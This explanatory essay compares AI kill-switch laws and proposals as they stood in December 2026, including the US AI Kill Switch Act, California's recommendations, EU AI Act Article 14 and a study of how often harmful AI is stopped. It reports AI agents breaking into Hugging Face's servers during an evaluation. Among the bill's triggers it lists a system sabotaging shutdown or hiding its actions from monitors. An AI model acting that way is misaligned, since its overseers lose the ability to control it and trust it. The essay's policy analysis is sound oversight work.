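Settling these points doesn't guarantee that anyone will act. US law requires escalators to have a marked stop button, which anyone may press. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

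The table shows how the main laws and proposals for AI stood at the start of December 2026.

| Law or proposal | Who must be able to stop a system | Who may order a stop | Who checks | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Large AI companies | Secretary of Homeland Security | Homeland Security, after an order | In a House committee |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | Federal agencies and contractors | No new government power | Not stated in the sponsors' summary | Proposed |
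| California's recommendations | Developers of large AI systems | State officials | Licensed auditors | Need legislation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Makers of high-risk systems, by design | People the user puts in charge of oversight | Usually the maker, then regulators | Applies from December 2027 |

### Orders without a kill-switch law

The US government has already stopped an AI model without using any of these laws. In June, the Commerce Department did so by sending Anthropic an export-control directive. According to Perez, the government never published the directive or stated its exact legal basis. The government cited a way to get around the safeguards, but Anthropic considered the method narrow and already known.

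Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It restored access in stages after training a filter to block the method the government had pointed to.

An executive order from a week earlier doesn't specify who may halt a model. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model that month too, but under a voluntary agreement. The government can evidently get a supplier to act quickly, but export controls govern foreign access, so they would be an awkward way to stop a dangerous agent that only Americans use.

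### Which companies would the AI Kill Switch Act cover?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on July 23. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company has duties under the bill if it meets three conditions:

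- It operates such a system, or a product that contains one.
- It offers the system to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses. The Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after.

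The company with 2,000 agents wouldn't be covered, because it uses a model but doesn't sell access to one. The model's developer probably would be, and a large software company that builds the model into its own products might be too. A developer that only publishes its weights for download probably wouldn't be covered.

The revenue test could leave out new models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from that model alone, its developer would have no duties for it until 2027 at the earliest. If revenue from the developer's earlier models also counts, a large developer is covered from the first day. The wording allows both readings, so Homeland Security should clarify it in its first update.

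### What would those companies have to do?

Homeland Security would have to require each covered company to maintain the ability to:

- stop the model from producing output
- cut off users' access
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose certain risks
- shut the system down.

Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* also lists reducing the system's computing power and disabling individual capabilities as required abilities. But the bill itself only requires Homeland Security to consider mandating those milder measures, along with moving services to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. These would be useful requirements, since a hospital that relies on a model would rather have an earlier version than none.

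All four abilities the bill requires concern the model and access to it, so using them wouldn't stop the invoice agent's payment at 2:10. The bill doesn't require anyone to trace delegated work, revoke credentials at outside services or show that nothing is still pending.

### When could Homeland Security order a stop?

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident:

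- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

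The last is far broader than the second. The bill's examples are serious, such as a system getting unauthorised access to its own weights. But an invoice agent that follows a fraudster's instructions is also pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend, so one £4,000 payment might count. A developer with millions of users could have to report thousands of such incidents, each within 15 days of learning about it.

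One advantage of the broad definition is that it lets Homeland Security step in when an agent first gets out of control. The department can act only after an incident has occurred, so under a narrow definition it might have to wait for deaths.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must carry it out and confirm that it has, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and warn users where practicable. As Anadolu Agency points out, Homeland Security gets no access to the company's servers and no switch of its own. The department must then verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection.

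The bill doesn't explicitly require companies to test their kill switches before an emergency, so a company could first learn that its switch doesn't work when it receives a shutdown order. CISA would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but it would have up to 180 days after the bill became law to do so, while the mandatory rules are due in 90 days.

### Appeals and penalties

The company has 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and must obey it in the meantime. If the department doesn't decide within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days after receiving the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

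This is a sensible sequence for an emergency, but the bill doesn't set an end date for an order or specify what evidence would justify a restart. An order can include suspending users whom the secretary identifies as a risk for breaking the law or just the service's own terms. Proportionality limits this power, but only the company can appeal, so a suspended user would have to rely on it to object.

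Violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day, rising to $20 million for defying an emergency order. At the higher rate, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. A company with $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so it might find it cheaper to pay than to obey. Homeland Security could then ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

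The bill also excuses a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering the defect. Read literally, the exception covers a kill switch that fails during an emergency. Congress should limit it to defects found in tests, which would also give companies a reason to run tests.

### Would the bill have covered the July breach?

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a test. By its interpretation, the bill also covers only systems offered to others, while most of the agents ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released. The text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days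 before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the bill fits the breach poorly.

The model's unreleased status may be the smaller problem, because the bill defines a covered system by what it cost to develop. The requirement to offer a system to others applies to the company, and OpenAI would probably meet it through the models it sells. Homeland Security could then argue that OpenAI's duties extend to any of its models that cost enough to develop, released or not.

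The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which did not include Hugging Face's servers. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the evaluation. Limiting the exclusion to conduct that stays inside the test environment would remove the doubt.

Even if the bill had applied, an order would have come too late. OpenAI learned on July 20 that its agents were responsible, and by then it was already shutting them down. Its report would have been due on August 4. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff found on June 27, the deadline would have been July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face.

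### The arguments and the votes

Moran, quoted in PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, defends the bill by saying that stewardship means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build". Lieu calls the bill common sense. It requires fairly little of the companies it covers, which sell access to their models and can already withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June. The emergency power is more controversial, because a government could misuse it and because Homeland Security will usually know less about a model than its developer does.

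Broadband Breakfast reported on November 26 that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants a vote before this Congress ends on January 3. Without one, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

The Democrats will control both chambers by then, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so with everyone voting the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Moran's support shows that some Republicans are willing, but finding that many would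 be hard.

### Other bills in Congress

The Stop Rogue AI Act is closer to what the company with 2,000 agents needs. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) says the bill would have NIST write guidance on listing every agent in an organisation, verifying who built each one, monitoring it, and revoking its access at any time. Federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. The guidance would be voluntary for other companies, and the summary doesn't mention any government power to order a shutdown.

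Its status is less clear. Gottheimer's office says he and Representative Mike Lawler introduced the bill on September 9, but a week later WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among bills not yet formally introduced.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, might have applied to OpenAI's unreleased model. WLRN reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could therefore act before a model was released or caused harm, but they would still need to know what was happening inside the company. The bill is changing, and Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, may go ahead without her Republican partner.

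Three other House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on November 19. It includes emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", but Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that the available summaries don't specify what evidence would show such a danger. The AI Kill Switch Act does list its triggers, though one is too broad.

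### California

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to fully shut down their models and to have outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025), his main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size rather than their risk. In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents.

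Newsom changed his mind about kill switches after the summer's incidents. On September 18, 2026, he ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by November 16, including a way to require a kill switch. The order didn't require any company to build one. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of what he asked for had been in the bill he vetoed.

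The agencies' report recommends that state officials be able to halt a model immediately. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that people will lose control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order but would have to obey it in the meantime. After each order, the state's emergency services office would investigate and update its guidance.

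These proposals fill several gaps in the federal bill. The state could act before any harm occurred, and an order would have a defined end. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers would also have to show they can shut their models down, and that the deadline for reporting a critical incident would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. If that deadline had applied to what OpenAI's staff found on June 27, the company would have had to tell the state by June 29, eight days before it restarted its evaluations.

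Licensed auditors would test developers' compliance. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they assess, so the report suggests the state could assign the auditors.

None of this is in force, and the legislature doesn't return until December 7. Congress could also restrict such state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting, although Trahan's revised outline would keep more protective state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu would reject a federal bill that prevents states from going further.

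### The EU's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them and use "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" to halt them in a safe state. No other rule in the table requires a safe state, and reaching one is the hardest part of stopping many agents.

The duty depends on what a system is for, not on what it cost to build. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes dispatching emergency services, so an agent that sends out ambulances would need a stop procedure, but the invoice agent probably wouldn't. Perez objects that requirements like this one leave too much open, including when someone may stop the system, what counts as a safe state and who is responsible if nobody acts in time. For the ambulance agent, a safe state would have to be one in which human dispatchers had taken over, and a stop button can't ensure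 that.

Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed it to December 2, 2027, for systems on the list of high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028, for AI that is part of products such as medical devices.

The article also doesn't let a government shut down a system directly. Other parts of the Act let national regulators make a company withdraw a dangerous system from the market, and let the European Commission make a developer restrict or recall a general-purpose model. Those procedures suit a product with a lasting defect better than an agent that has to be stopped within minutes.

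UK ministers might be able to close a British data centre under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, although the Act wasn't written for AI. It lets them make temporary regulations, which can prohibit particular activities, but only when an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare and existing law might be too slow or too weak. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most, and ministers couldn't use them to close a data centre in California.

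### Perez's count of AI incidents

Perez studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents, using rules Perez had set in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, no one stopped the system.

That doesn't mean no stop was possible in those 970 cases. Perez separately examined whether somebody could have stopped the system and, if so, whether the legal authority or the technical capacity was missing. The 80% also isn't the failure rate of kill switches, because the study starts from cases of harm and would miss an agent that somebody stopped before it did any. Fixing the rules in advance kept Perez from adjusting them to suit the results, and using a second model can catch some of the first one's errors. But the two models were probably trained on much of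 the same text, so they may make the same mistakes, especially on a question as speculative as what could have stopped a system.

Perez argues that stopping AI is mainly a problem of regulatory design. The findings support this for informational, economic and societal harms, where the missing element was mostly legal or institutional. They don't support it for physical harms and for agents, where a kill switch matters most and the missing element was mostly technical. A law could still help by requiring companies to build the technical means, as Perez also proposes.

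The July incident doesn't fit either explanation well. On June 27, OpenAI had the legal right and the tools to stop its agents, but its staff advised against doing so. Perez's broader category of "institutional" causes might include that decision. If so, the remedy is a rule about when a company must use its own kill switch, like OpenAI's new 30-minute deadline, and a government's power to order a stop wouldn't have helped.

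Perez also surveyed 40 laws, frameworks and other instruments for governing AI in the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The AI Kill Switch Act would do better on preservation because it protects a model's weights and records.

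### Do any of these rules require hardware or assign the keys?

Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor Article 14 requires hardware to enforce a stop. A company could comply with either through software alone, even software its own agents could reach. The published summaries of the Stop Rogue AI Act and of California's recommendations don't mention a hardware requirement either. The Chip Security Act, as introduced, would require chips to verify their location, not to shut down.

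None of them specifies who must hold the keys. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would keep the keys to its own system, because Homeland Security would send it an order rather than a signed command. The company could store its revocation key with its agents' passwords, or give it to one employee, without clearly breaking the rules.

Homeland Security could correct some of this when it writes the detailed rules. It could require a stop that the agents' own credentials can't disable, a quorum for restarting, and a yearly drill with the real key. It could also set a time limit for obeying an emergency order, since the bill requires a company to obey only "as soon as practicable". A company that couldn't reach enough of its key holders on a Sunday night might argue that Monday was the earliest practicable time.
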